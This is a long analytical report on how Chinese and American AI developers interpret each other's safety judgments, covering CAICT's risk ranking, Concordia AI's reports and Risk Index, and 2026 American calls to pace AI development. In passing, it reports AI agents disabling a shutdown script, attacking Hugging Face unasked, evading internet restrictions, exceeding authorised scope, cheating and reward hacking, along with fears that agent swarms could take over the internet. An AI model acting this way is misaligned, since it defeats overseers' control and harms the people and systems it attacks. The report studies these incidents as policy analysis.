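Each company's comments on a draft would be much better evidence, especially if a company had asked TC260 to strengthen or delete a passage about loss of control. Companies' assessments of their own models would be better still. An official of one of the drafting bodies, quoted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), said China wants to combine such self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If that happens, Chinese regulators could learn a good deal about companies' risk judgments, but American developers would learn only what was published.

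### Why CAICT gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority

In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report that ranks AI risks by how urgently China should deal with them. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the ranking takes into account how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is.

| Priority | Risk | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe harms that current systems already cause | Serious and likely |
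| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at an experimental stage, or threats of limited scope | Little present danger |

CAICT rates the severity of loss of control as very high and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation, but an American developer could easily read its "medium to low priority" as "medium to low danger".

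The ranking is still open to question. Suppose a data leak has a 50% chance of happening in a given year and would do 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 0.1% chance and would do 10,000 units. The expected harm is 0.5 units from the leak and 10 units from loss of control, so the less likely event is twenty times as important. CAICT may also be counting the same fact twice, since loss of control seems unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature.

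CAICT made this judgment before the incidents of summer 2026, so its view of the likelihood may have changed. But CAICT was ranking loss of control over AGI, and an agent that disables a shutdown script is a much smaller problem, so those incidents don't directly contradict the report.

CAICT's tests also indicate its priorities. In the same report, it published results for 15 Chinese coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although its president had previously called those risks important.

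The ranking is the view of CAICT, a state think tank, and a developer might disagree with it. It may still affect what developers examine, because CAICT also runs tests for Chinese companies and oversees their safety commitments. A company that followed the ranking would look for misuse of its coding model first and could reasonably leave loss of control until later.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary

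Brookings, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have tried to reduce misunderstandings with a shared glossary. They developed it through their unofficial dialogue on AI, with money from two private foundations, then published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. China Focus explains that the glossary puts American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security side by side, so the two groups didn't have to agree on a single wording.

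China Focus singles out "frontier model" and "autonomous capability" as terms that the glossary defines more precisely than either government does. If one side used "frontier model" for the most capable models in the world and the other used it for the most capable models in its own country, they would disagree about whether the Seoul commitments covered Kimi K3, even if they agreed about how dangerous K3 was.

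A glossary can't show how likely a developer thinks a danger is. Two companies could define loss of control the same way, yet one could put the chance at 10% and the other at one in a million. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing research group Concordia AI, told The Standard that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". More precise definitions would help with the framing but would do little to change which risks each side puts first.

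The glossary also has limited reach. China Focus points out that nothing brings the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency, and suggests appointing people to connect the dialogue with NIST and TC260. Even then, an engineer at Zhipu writing a model card would not have to use the definitions.

Some speakers may prefer to leave the meaning of *anquan* vague. A Chinese company that promises to improve AI *anquan* can satisfy both a regulator who cares about political content and a foreign customer who cares about hacking, without saying which concern it will work on first. Readers who know all the word's possible meanings would still have to ask the company which one it intended.

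### What machine translation leaves unsolved

An American developer can now get a readable translation of a Chinese document in seconds, but the remaining mistakes can be hard to notice. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025), an English summary, has the words "ChatGPT said:" at the top, so somebody evidently pasted in a chatbot's answer. The summary calls the document the "AI Security Governance Framework", although the official English title has "Safety". "Security" is a defensible translation, but the summary doesn't mention that the Chinese word can mean either.

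Human translators at Xinhua made the same choice in 2024, and a chatbot can at least explain its choice if asked. A reader could tell the chatbot to leave *anquan* in Chinese and note which harm each passage describes. That would solve much of the vocabulary problem, but only for readers who already know that *anquan* is ambiguous.

Readers also need to know who is speaking. They would not learn from a perfect translation of Chen Yixin's article that a minister of state security has different responsibilities from the CAC, or that neither speaks for Alibaba. They must also find the document, which is difficult when it is on a platform that foreign search tools can't reach. And translation can't help if a company has never written down its judgment of a risk.

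The language barrier is probably higher for Americans than for Chinese researchers. ChinAI describes Chinese scholars and policymakers as very well informed about foreign work. It found that a CAICT report on AI *anquan* cited a German study of jailbreaks and Stanford University's AI Index. In the same issue, Ding asked readers to help translate the full report into English. Machine translation should therefore help American developers more than Chinese ones, if they look for Chinese documents to translate.

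## Concordia AI's reports on safety work in China

American developers without the staff to find and translate Chinese documents can turn to Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that publishes reports, test results and a newsletter in English. For example, *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of the newsletter, covered CAICT's low ranking of loss of control. Concordia's choice of what to cover can therefore affect what American developers believe about their Chinese rivals.

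### Who runs Concordia and who pays it

Brian Tse founded Concordia and runs it as a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile from a British research centre, he advises the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai. He also sits on the safety committee of the AIIA, the alliance behind the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng used to work for a professor at Peking University and has helped write the international scientific report on AI safety, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. These connections give Concordia access to people whom American developers rarely meet, but they also mean that Concordia is describing to foreigners an alliance its founder advises.

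Its funding is harder to trace. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) wrote in *The State of AI Safety in China* that no government or political group funded Concordia. They disclosed that Concordia had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said this work was unrelated to the report. They didn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether the report describes Concordia's own clients. The Bush China Foundation's page *Brian Tse* says that Tse has advised some of the world's leading AI firms, but doesn't name them.

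### What the reports count

Concordia published its first report on the state of AI safety in China in October 2023. The report was about 160 pages long and aimed to fill a gap in foreigners' knowledge, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a forum post. Tse shared it with other guests at the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn. Concordia also briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. A second edition followed in May 2024. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive website, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

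For the 2024 edition, Zhou and colleagues collected papers from the previous year to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They kept only research on large models or on AI for science, which excluded a good deal of safety work on smaller models. They found roughly 130 papers, and the rate rose from 6 a month in the first seven months to nearly 15 a month in the last six. But Chinese research on large models was presumably growing overall, so the increase doesn't show that safety took up a larger share of researchers' attention.

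To identify the main research groups, Concordia looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually direct the work. A group qualified if one of these people had at least three papers. The 2023 list used a lower threshold and had 13 groups. In 2024 Concordia dropped five, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, leaving 11. The decline therefore reflects stricter criteria rather than a loss of interest.

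Eight of the 11 groups had a leading researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award, or who ranked among the most cited scientists. These honours covered whole careers, so they are only weak evidence that the safety papers were good.

### How much of the research comes from developers

At least seven of the 11 groups belonged to universities. The others included the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the American-owned Microsoft Research Asia. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was on the list for work on watermarks and on making models forget unwanted material. But Zhou and colleagues left ByteDance off their map because researchers based in the United States had done that work. The list is a useful guide to Chinese scientists, but readers can learn very little from it about DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

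A smaller sample from early 2025 looks similar. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarised seven technical papers. One came from Alibaba, whose researchers found that a debate between two strong models can help a weaker model learn to supervise a stronger one. Another had contributors from Xiaohongshu, a social media company. The other five came from universities, state-backed institutes and Microsoft. Concordia picked these papers as noteworthy, so they can't give a reliable percentage. The Alibaba paper does show that somebody at the company studies how to oversee models more capable than their supervisors.

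Concordia's method also favours universities. Professors are the last author on many papers, while a company may never publish its safety tests. A developer with fifty safety researchers and no papers would not appear. Universities and companies also overlap. Zhipu, for example, grew out of research at Tsinghua and may share ideas with people there.

Zhou and colleagues relied on technical papers, corporate reports and remarks by executives for information about the companies themselves. They called internal company practices "largely a black box".

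| Company | What Concordia found by May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | Trained models to follow users' intentions and avoid harmful or controversial content, with no tests for severe risks |
| DeepSeek | Stated that it wanted to align its V2 model with human values, but reported no safety benchmarks |
| Alibaba | Published a report covering robustness, human values and watermarks |
| Tencent | Devoted a chapter of a report to value alignment |
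| Baidu | Published an article on red-teaming, mostly about content control |
| Ant Group | Claimed that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, which outsiders could not verify |

The same report gives some evidence of individual leaders' views. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, was one of three experts who wanted companies to devote a minimum share of their money or staff to safety. The minimums they proposed ranged from 10% to 20%. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed a statement of red lines with Chinese and foreign scientists. Both men's companies signed the Seoul commitments, so these are useful clues, although a leader's opinion doesn't bind a company.

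Concordia has written more about companies since then. *AI Safety in China #26* mentions that 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026. Issues from that autumn covered ByteDance's new safety department, DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking and Moonshot's decision to limit its model's hacking ability.

### The framework written with Shanghai AI Laboratory

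In July 2025 Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which resembles the safety frameworks of American developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says they meant it as an example for other developers to adopt. The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before continuing. A red line marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines in biology if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents.

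The framework covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and wider harm to society. The laboratory's web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This definition is much narrower than the Chinese word *shikong*, which can also describe a malfunctioning robot.

The laboratory applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models in the same month. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that no model crossed a red line. None crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the one for persuasion. By February 2026, the laboratory had added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios to the tests, according to an updated version of the paper.

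No private Chinese developer appears to have adopted the framework as its own policy, but it could still reach companies through national standards. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026 and made Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, its chair.

### Zhipu's companion framework

Zhipu came closest to adopting the framework in November 2026, when it published a companion document with Concordia. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the red and yellow lines from the framework's July 2026 version and recommends that a developer suspend or postpone an open release if the model crosses a red line. Three of the eight named contributors work for Zhipu, which had told the Future of Life Institute in the spring that it had no official safety framework.

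Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. They say developers should also test what a skilled attacker could get from the model after removing its safeguards. They consider removing hazardous training data one of the most durable defences, and Moonshot had announced a measure of this kind the month before.

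An American developer can learn more about Zhipu's reasoning from this document than from its survey answers. In July, a Zhipu engineer argued that few people have the computing power to use the best open models dangerously. The new document partly supports this view, but adds that one professional team could strip a model's safeguards and share the result with ordinary users. But Concordia supplied the other five contributors, so an outsider can't tell which arguments came from Zhipu.

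The document also falls short of what Zhipu promised in Seoul. It advises developers in general and doesn't commit Zhipu to following the advice. It recommends setting thresholds by a "holistic judgment" that weighs a model's abilities and likely users against society's ability to cope. Two honest readers could apply that test to the same model and disagree. The contributors also ask for only light checks on models much less capable than the best closed ones, so the ability level that qualifies for them will rise as American models improve.

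Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. That reason is sensible in a document about how to release models, but the omission leaves Zhipu's own estimate of the danger unknown.

Concordia AI presents GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release and writes that Zhipu published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its source is Zhipu's launch-day statement, which can show only what Zhipu planned. A more independent group would probably have asked for the evaluation results before using the case as an example for others.

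### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia also tests models itself. In late 2025 it launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent and xAI. Its four risk areas are cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

Concordia uses public benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score in each area, then combines them into a Risk Index. A capable model with weak safeguards gets a high index. But two models can get the same index even if one's developer has done far less about safety. Suppose, to simplify, that risk equals capability multiplied by the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. A model with a capability of 80 that answers 25% of them would score 20, and so would a model with a capability of 40 that answers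 50%.

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, compared the highest index that any model had reached with the highest a year earlier.

| Area | Rise in the highest index | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The best score on one set of hacking exercises rose from 25 to 40 |
| Biological risks | 38% | On one test, 35% of models refused fewer than a fifth of harmful requests |
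| Chemical risks | 17% | A quarter of models refused fewer than 40% of harmful requests |
| Loss of control | 50% | Only four models scored above 80 for honesty |

The highest index reached so far cannot fall, even if most new models are safer, and one bad model is enough to raise it. The loss-of-control figure also depends partly on honesty tests. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities or plans, but a model can lie without being able to escape human control.

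The results for individual companies do not divide neatly by country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices in all four areas. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax reached early peaks in cyber, biological and chemical risk, then improved. Tencent's index for biological risk rose steeply, as did xAI's for loss of control. MiniMax's improvement is notable because there is so little other evidence about the company. It may have strengthened its safeguards deliberately, but the reason for the change cannot be determined from the scores.

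In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers may care more about misuse, or they may find it easier to train models to refuse requests than to be honest.

On 19 July Concordia launched a second version of the platform, and in August it said that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes to the tests or scoring, so comparing the new figures with the percentages from 2025 is risky. A real increase would fit the British government's finding that the best closed models had made large jumps in hacking ability in April.

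### What an intermediary adds and may distort

Concordia AI finds details that most American developers would miss. For instance, it reported that CAICT had asked the companies behind the AIIA commitments to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. An American developer could learn from this that the Chinese signatories had at least faced the question of how to measure severe risk.

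Some of Concordia's summaries are more encouraging than the evidence they summarise. *AI Safety in China #26* opens with five main points, four of which describe growing attention to AI safety. One of these is that CAICT had expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception and loss of control. Concordia reports only further down that CAICT's published results had become narrower in 2025 and that its tests for early 2026 would cover only some of the new risks. But Concordia also publishes bad news. It reported that CAICT gave loss of control a low priority, criticised DeepSeek and Zhipu for not testing severe risks, and found that American models had the best safety results.

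Concordia's choice of subject may mislead readers more than its tone does. Zhou and colleagues concentrate on severe risks and note that Chinese industry groups work mainly on content and data security. The China Media Project gives an example of that other work, a set of sample questions testing whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Someone who reads only Concordia's reports could overestimate how much of a Chinese company's safety effort goes into preventing catastrophes.

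Concordia also depends on goodwill to hold events and to keep working with companies and state laboratories. It held its own forum at the World AI Conference in 2025, according to its *Special Edition*. It now scores developers' models while writing guidance with one of those developers, Zhipu. There is no evidence that this has changed a score, but Concordia would lose more by judging Zhipu harshly in public than an organisation with no ties to the company would.

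Summaries for foreign audiences leave out more detail. In her 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, based on Concordia's report, Ng had time to cover only government policy. She explained that Chinese developers must assess the safety of their own models when they register them with the authorities. American developers would learn more from those assessments than from most of what Concordia can publish, but don't normally see them.

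American readers have other sources in English, but these are less independent of Concordia than they seem. Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI has recommended Concordia's report. The Carnegie Endowment has written its own account of China's AI safety network, but it has also hosted a workshop with Concordia. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rely on the same few people, they may all make the same mistake about China, and comparing their conclusions won't correct it.

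The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) provides a partial check. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. It lists crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and describes the conditions that could lead to catastrophe as poorly understood. But it states that it doesn't represent the position of any individual or institution, so an American developer can't treat that ranking as MiniMax's or Tencent's.

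### Whether Chinese developers have a similar guide

Chinese developers have no obvious equivalent to Concordia for studying American ones, but they need it less because American companies publish their frameworks and system cards in English, which many Chinese researchers read. According to Zhou and colleagues, by early 2024 Tencent had discussed OpenAI's spending on the control of future AI systems, and Baidu's security team had written about how OpenAI tested GPT-4 for biological misuse. Concordia also helps Chinese developers follow American ones by running a Chinese-language WeChat account and scoring American models on the same tests as Chinese ones.

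A Chinese developer's main difficulty is deciding which American documents to believe. A guide in Chinese could point out where a company's practice differs from its promises, as it seems to at xAI, especially if the guide's writers knew people at the American companies and took no money from them.

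## How American calls to slow AI development were read in China

In 2026 many people at American AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. A Chinese developer that believed these warnings would have learned something valuable about systems more capable than its own. But Anthropic, which gave the most prominent warning, also wanted to keep China behind in AI, so Chinese readers had reason to doubt the warning.

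### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading American developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes their request that the US government "support an international effort" to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, a milder demand than an immediate slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it.

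An international effort could include China, but the signatories addressed their request to the US government. Petitioning a foreign government would probably have been risky for an employee of a Chinese company.

There is no evidence that anyone at a Chinese company signed. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the signatories as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but it also names Ilya Sutskever, who runs a separate start-up. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. A Chinese signatory could be among the anonymous entries, but the entry would not show that person's employer.

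### Amodei's essay

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This comes closer to a public risk judgment than anything from DeepSeek or Moonshot, because he named a harm, a period and a scale. But he said only that it "could" happen and gave no probability.

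His plan has three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Chinese developers have no part in the second step, and their government would negotiate for them in the third. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether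 it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

In the meantime, Amodei wants the United States to stay well ahead. He argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models.

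The New Indian Express notes that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. It considers this emphasis mistaken, and cites a preprint that models the AI race as a game between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, not when it runs short of chips. If the result holds outside the model, American developers have a practical reason to want Chinese developers to believe their warnings.

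### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies also held back some of their own work. Axios, PTI and Reuters reported OpenAI's steps, and Anthropic described its August pause in a post on its alignment and security efforts. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, covers the delay Amodei announced in a second essay in November.

| Public by | Company | What it held back | Circumstances |
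|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for deployment | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Several weeks of training in higher-risk environments | Its own models had been involved in less severe incidents |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training and other tool-using work with its most capable models | An agent had got around internet restrictions |
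| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic | At least six weeks of pretraining for its next model, and new frontier releases | It wanted better security, alignment and detection of misuse |

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. It said that no incident had prompted the delay and promised to extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly 12 to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

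### Responses in China

China's Foreign Ministry replied to the September essay two days after it came out. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also said all parties should work together on AI. In the quoted remarks, he discussed how countries should treat each other but took no position on whether AI agents could soon seize the internet.

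State media were more direct. An editorial in the newspaper Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook". The newsletter writer Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. An American who relied on that version would mistake a newspaper's opinion for Xi's.

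The article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, appeared on the same day as Amodei's essay, so it was hardly a reply, but it helps explain why the essay was received so poorly. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Chen accused unnamed countries of using trade blacklists, technology controls and closed models to protect their advantages in the name of national security. Amodei was asking for more of these measures.

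The evidence on academics is thinner. ChinaTalk writes that political analysts in Beijing examine opinion polls and American companies' balance sheets for motives, and look for signs of a coordinated plan against China. In its view, they often miss that Americans sincerely hold their beliefs and that they disagree with each other. But this is a general description by an outside newsletter, and individual scholars may have read the essay differently.

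The most striking response came from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who writes the low-level code that makes the company's models run fast. In mid-September he published a personal essay about AI overtaking his skills, which got more than 100,000 views on WeChat, according to ITHome. Liu feared a future in which a few companies control the best AI while everyone else makes do with weak systems. He particularly did not want Anthropic to control it, and compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He wrote that he had stayed at DeepSeek because it makes powerful AI cheap and open.

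Liu did not dismiss the dangers of AI. He described people as fixated on destroying themselves, and said he had to join the arms race because other companies' models would advance even if he held his own back. American developers make much the same argument about China. But Liu emphasised the danger of who would control AI, while Amodei worried more that nobody would control it.

The next day Liu clarified that the passage about Anthropic was his own opinion, not any company's position. ChinaTalk reports that as of 18 September DeepSeek had neither supported him nor asked him to take the essay down, and comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly on his side. Some coverage also made his message more pointed. The DoNews column *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* presents Liu's essay as a blow against the American "consensus" on slowing down, and adds that a slowdown protects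 the leader but is suicide for the company chasing it. This last claim is the columnist's, but a foreign reader could easily mistake it for DeepSeek's view.

### Why Chinese companies may have stayed silent

No Chinese developer appears to have issued a company response to the letter or the essay. The fact that Amodei had not asked them for anything may be enough to explain this. It would also have been awkward for them to agree with him after the Foreign Ministry had spoken, especially since he wanted to cut off their chips, and disagreeing would have meant arguing publicly against caution in the month an official at their own regulator warned about models escaping from tests.

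Political limits on speech may also have discouraged Chinese companies from joining the debate. Liu broke off a passage about communism, saying he was worried it wouldn't get past the censors. An executive at a company that needs approval for its next model has more to lose than an engineer with a personal blog. The companies' absence from this debate therefore gives American developers little evidence of how concerned those companies are about AI risk.

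### Whether the alarm is real

A Chinese developer could conclude that the Americans are frightened of what they have built. The pauses are the best evidence for this, because OpenAI and Anthropic lost time and revenue by pausing. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic held back its own releases while Google was putting these out.

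A Chinese developer can see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out, but it cannot verify Anthropic's claim that pretraining hasn't started. The delays could also have technical or financial causes.

Employees who criticise their own companies are another source. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts, in which he wrote that the fear was not a marketing stunt and that executives who sound measured in the press are more afraid in private. He gave up his job to say this, which makes it more credible than a company's press release, though it is still one man's account of other people's conversations.

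A Chinese developer could reasonably doubt how frightened Anthropic is, however, because in February 2026 the company made its caution depend on its rivals. It removed its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says the events of the following months changed his mind. The November delay partly supports him, because Anthropic went ahead with it even though he says American developers are seldom far apart.

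TC260's September framework cited industry reports of misbehaving models, so some Chinese experts evidently believed at least part of what American companies reported. People in China could therefore accept the Americans' evidence about their agents while rejecting Amodei's proposals.

### What Anthropic could gain

The commercial explanation is that Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown, because a rule that slows everybody equally tends to preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race in September, when Amodei proposed slowing it down. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, similarly complained about the second essay that big companies with large legal teams would end up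 writing the rules and shutting others out.

HK01's *起底Anthropic（一）*, the first part of a hostile Chinese series, puts Anthropic's share offering at about 980 million shares at $83 each, or roughly $81 billion, with trading due to begin on 19 November. Amodei's warning could also have served as advertising to those investors.

The timing of the pretraining delay fits this explanation less well. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after trading was due to begin, when the news could no longer help sell the new shares and might well have lowered their price. A suspicious reader would reply that he waited until the company had raised the money.

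Anthropic's waiting periods can be read both ways. The company now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He may think 14 days is the longest a company can wait without falling too far behind competitors that don't, or he may want a rule that slows those competitors as much as it slows Anthropic.

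Unexpectedly, the HK01 series argues that commercial motives can't fully explain why Anthropic turns away Chinese customers and campaigns against chip exports by Nvidia, its own supplier and investor. It concludes that a kind of apocalyptic theology drives the company. That description is abusive, and the series makes other claims about Anthropic's influence in Washington that need better evidence. But it seems to accept that the company's leaders believe what they say about AI.

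### The wish to keep China behind

Anthropic has openly argued for holding China back in AI. In a paper on the competition in 2028, it says that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company in the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. According to HK01, Anthropic had asked the US government for tighter chip controls in April 2025, long before the attack on Hugging Face, so it did not adopt this position in response to the attack.

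Chinese developers that publish their weights had another reason for suspicion. In July, technology companies signed a statement in favour of open models. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later. In that position, Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States and about criminals misusing AI. He also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

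Even a sincere American slowdown could hurt Chinese companies, which adopt techniques that American companies have already proven and learn from their published models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to thirteen or fourteen months, if it couldn't follow the Americans closely. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies might lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The loss would be much the same whether the Americans delayed out of fear or to deprive Chinese developers of those models.

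None of this shows that the alarm is insincere. Someone who believes that AI may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet has more reason to care which government gets it first. Many Chinese readers find it hard to believe that someone could hold both concerns. When ChinaTalk's writer explained Amodei's view to a well-travelled Chinese AI professional at a conference in Seoul, the professional asked whether there was really nothing more to it.

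The evidence about China policy also comes overwhelmingly from Anthropic. It doesn't necessarily reflect the views of everyone who signed the July letter, since an engineer at Meta could want a way to slow AI down but still oppose chip controls.

### Political pressure in the United States

American developers can say far more about AI risk than Chinese ones, but they also need the goodwill of a government that opposes slowing down. The Los Angeles Times reports that the day after Amodei's essay, Donald Trump played down calls for his administration to intervene and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to the New Indian Express, he also dismissed fear of AI as a hoax.

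Technology executives had helped make competition with China the standard answer to such fears. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement, addressed to the new president, that read "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI when arguing against safety regulation.

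Qian found the same way of thinking on a trip to Washington. Several people told her that the United States should first use stricter controls on China to get further ahead, so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A developer can use this "but China" argument to postpone a slowdown indefinitely, whatever its own tests show.

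This makes American statements harder to interpret, because a Chinese developer can't tell how much an American company fears AI from how much it says about China. A company that wants to keep going has a reason to talk about the Chinese threat, and so does one that wants to slow down, because it must persuade Washington that China won't benefit. Amodei's passages on chips are probably sincere, given how long Anthropic has held that position, but they would also have been useful political cover.

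### Are American system cards easy to read?

A Chinese developer that distrusts speeches can read the technical documents instead. American system cards are far more detailed than what most Chinese developers publish. But even a detailed card wouldn't fully explain why Amodei became alarmed, because it covers only one model and he was worried about the speed of progress and what later models might do together.

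Companies also remove details from the reports they publish. Amodei's essay, for example, links to the redacted version of a risk report that Anthropic produced in August 2026. Readers can't tell whether the missing passages would worry them more or less. Checking the rest is difficult too, because Anthropic bars users in China and, since September 2025, companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chinese developers therefore have no authorised way to rerun a system card's tests on Claude.

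Amodei himself doesn't think published promises are enough, so he wants the embedded evaluators to confirm that companies follow the practices they describe. That would help a Chinese developer only if it trusted the evaluators, and his example of an evaluator is METR, which is American.

Chinese engineers may find the incident reports easier to judge than the speeches or the system cards. DeepSeek's staff have seen their own agents cheat, so they can compare an American account of a misbehaving agent with their own experience.

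## Export controls on AI models in both countries

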